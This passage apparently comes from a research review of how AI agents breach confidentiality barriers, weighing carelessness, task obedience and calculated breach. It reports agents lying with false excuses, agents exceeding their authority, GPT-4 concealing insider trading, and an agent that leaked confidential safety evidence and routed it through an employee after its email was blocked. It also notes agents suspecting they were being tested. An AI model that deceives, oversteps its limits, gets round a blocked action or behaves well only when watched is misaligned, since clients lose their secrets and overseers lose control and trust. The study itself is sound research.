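or by more than 50 points. Since the actual increase was much smaller, whether an agent leaks must depend largely on the task, and an agent that meets the same task again will usually do the same thing.

But in the trading experiment, some models behaved very differently when only the wording changed. A ranking of outcomes should not depend on how they are described, so these models seem to follow patterns that particular words trigger. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 made the same choice under every wording. An agent with unified goals would do that, but so would one with a firm habit of refusing to trade on tips. These experiments cannot distinguish the two, because none measured whether a model's choices in many different situations serve a single aim.

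### Carelessness, obedience and calculation

A barrier made by instruction can fail because the agent is careless, because it does whatever its task seems to require, or because it works out that a breach would serve its goals. The argument against barriers that an agent enforces on itself applies directly only to the third case.

Carelessness probably explains most of the leaks in *AgentCIScope*, since the tasks did not require the private details. Carelessness also fits the findings of Green and colleagues, who read 100 answers with leaks. The most common cause, at about 40%, was the model misunderstanding the situation. Some models reasoned that a detail was less sensitive than other details, or assumed that anyone who asked for it could be trusted.

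Obedience to the task better explains the false excuses in *Trilemma*. The agents were trying to do what their employees wanted, and nobody had told them to lie. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes the same tendency more generally. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

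An agent that breaches a barrier to complete its task has a goal, even if someone else supplied it. Shkolnikov objects that Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-4 both its role and its objective, and compares such a model to a person reading out a misleading script. This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4 had developed deceptive aims of its own. But a leaked secret harms the client just as much when the agent's goal came from its prompt, so the argument against self-held barriers does not depend on the source of the goal.

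Agents that follow instructions call for different remedies from agents that calculate whether to breach a barrier. In *Trilemma*, a more strongly worded instruction reduced disclosure from 71% to 1% without adding a penalty or making discovery more likely. In the payoff model, such an instruction has no effect unless the agent values following instructions. The large reduction therefore suggests that the agents were mostly following instructions rather than weighing up a breach.

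An agent that weighs gains against risks should breach its barrier more often when it has more to gain or is less likely to be caught. According to Aithos, Scheurer and colleagues found that GPT-4's behaviour varied with the pressure to perform and the likelihood of getting caught. But describing a different risk also changes the text, and the new wording might itself affect behaviour, since changing only the company name changed Llama's.

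Shkolnikov proposes a cleaner test that compares two lies. A model that has traded on a tip can protect its profit by denying that it did so, whereas a model that has not traded gains nothing by falsely claiming that it did. If the model prefers the profitable lie to the pointless one, the advantage is probably part of the reason. His experiments with two families of open-weight models had mixed results. Some behaviour that looked deceptive did not come from calculating the advantage of a lie, but in other cases the other party's knowledge affected the model's preference for misleading them.

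The clearest examples of calculated breaches come from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, in which Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for them. In their scenario, an agent at a fictional version of an AI company finds evidence against a safety claim the company is about to publish. It raises the matter internally, and the company's leaders tell it to drop the subject. Across 13 models with 20 runs each, the agent itself sent or tried to send confidential information outside the company in 9 of the 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for three of these, and no other model accounted for more than one.

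In an earlier run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the company's system blocked the message. The agent then gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies. It knew the information was confidential, had a goal that disclosure would serve, and tried another way to disclose it when the first failed. It resembles the agent in the argument much more closely than an agent that carelessly forwards a background check does, although its motive was to correct a misleading safety claim. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, so their figures do not show how common it is in ordinary use.

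Low leak rates in experiments are also hard to interpret if the agent suspects it is being tested. Taraz and colleagues often saw agents remark that their situation might be a test. A careless agent would probably leak information anyway, but a calculating agent that expected someone to read the transcript would have good reason to keep its barrier until it believed nobody was watching.
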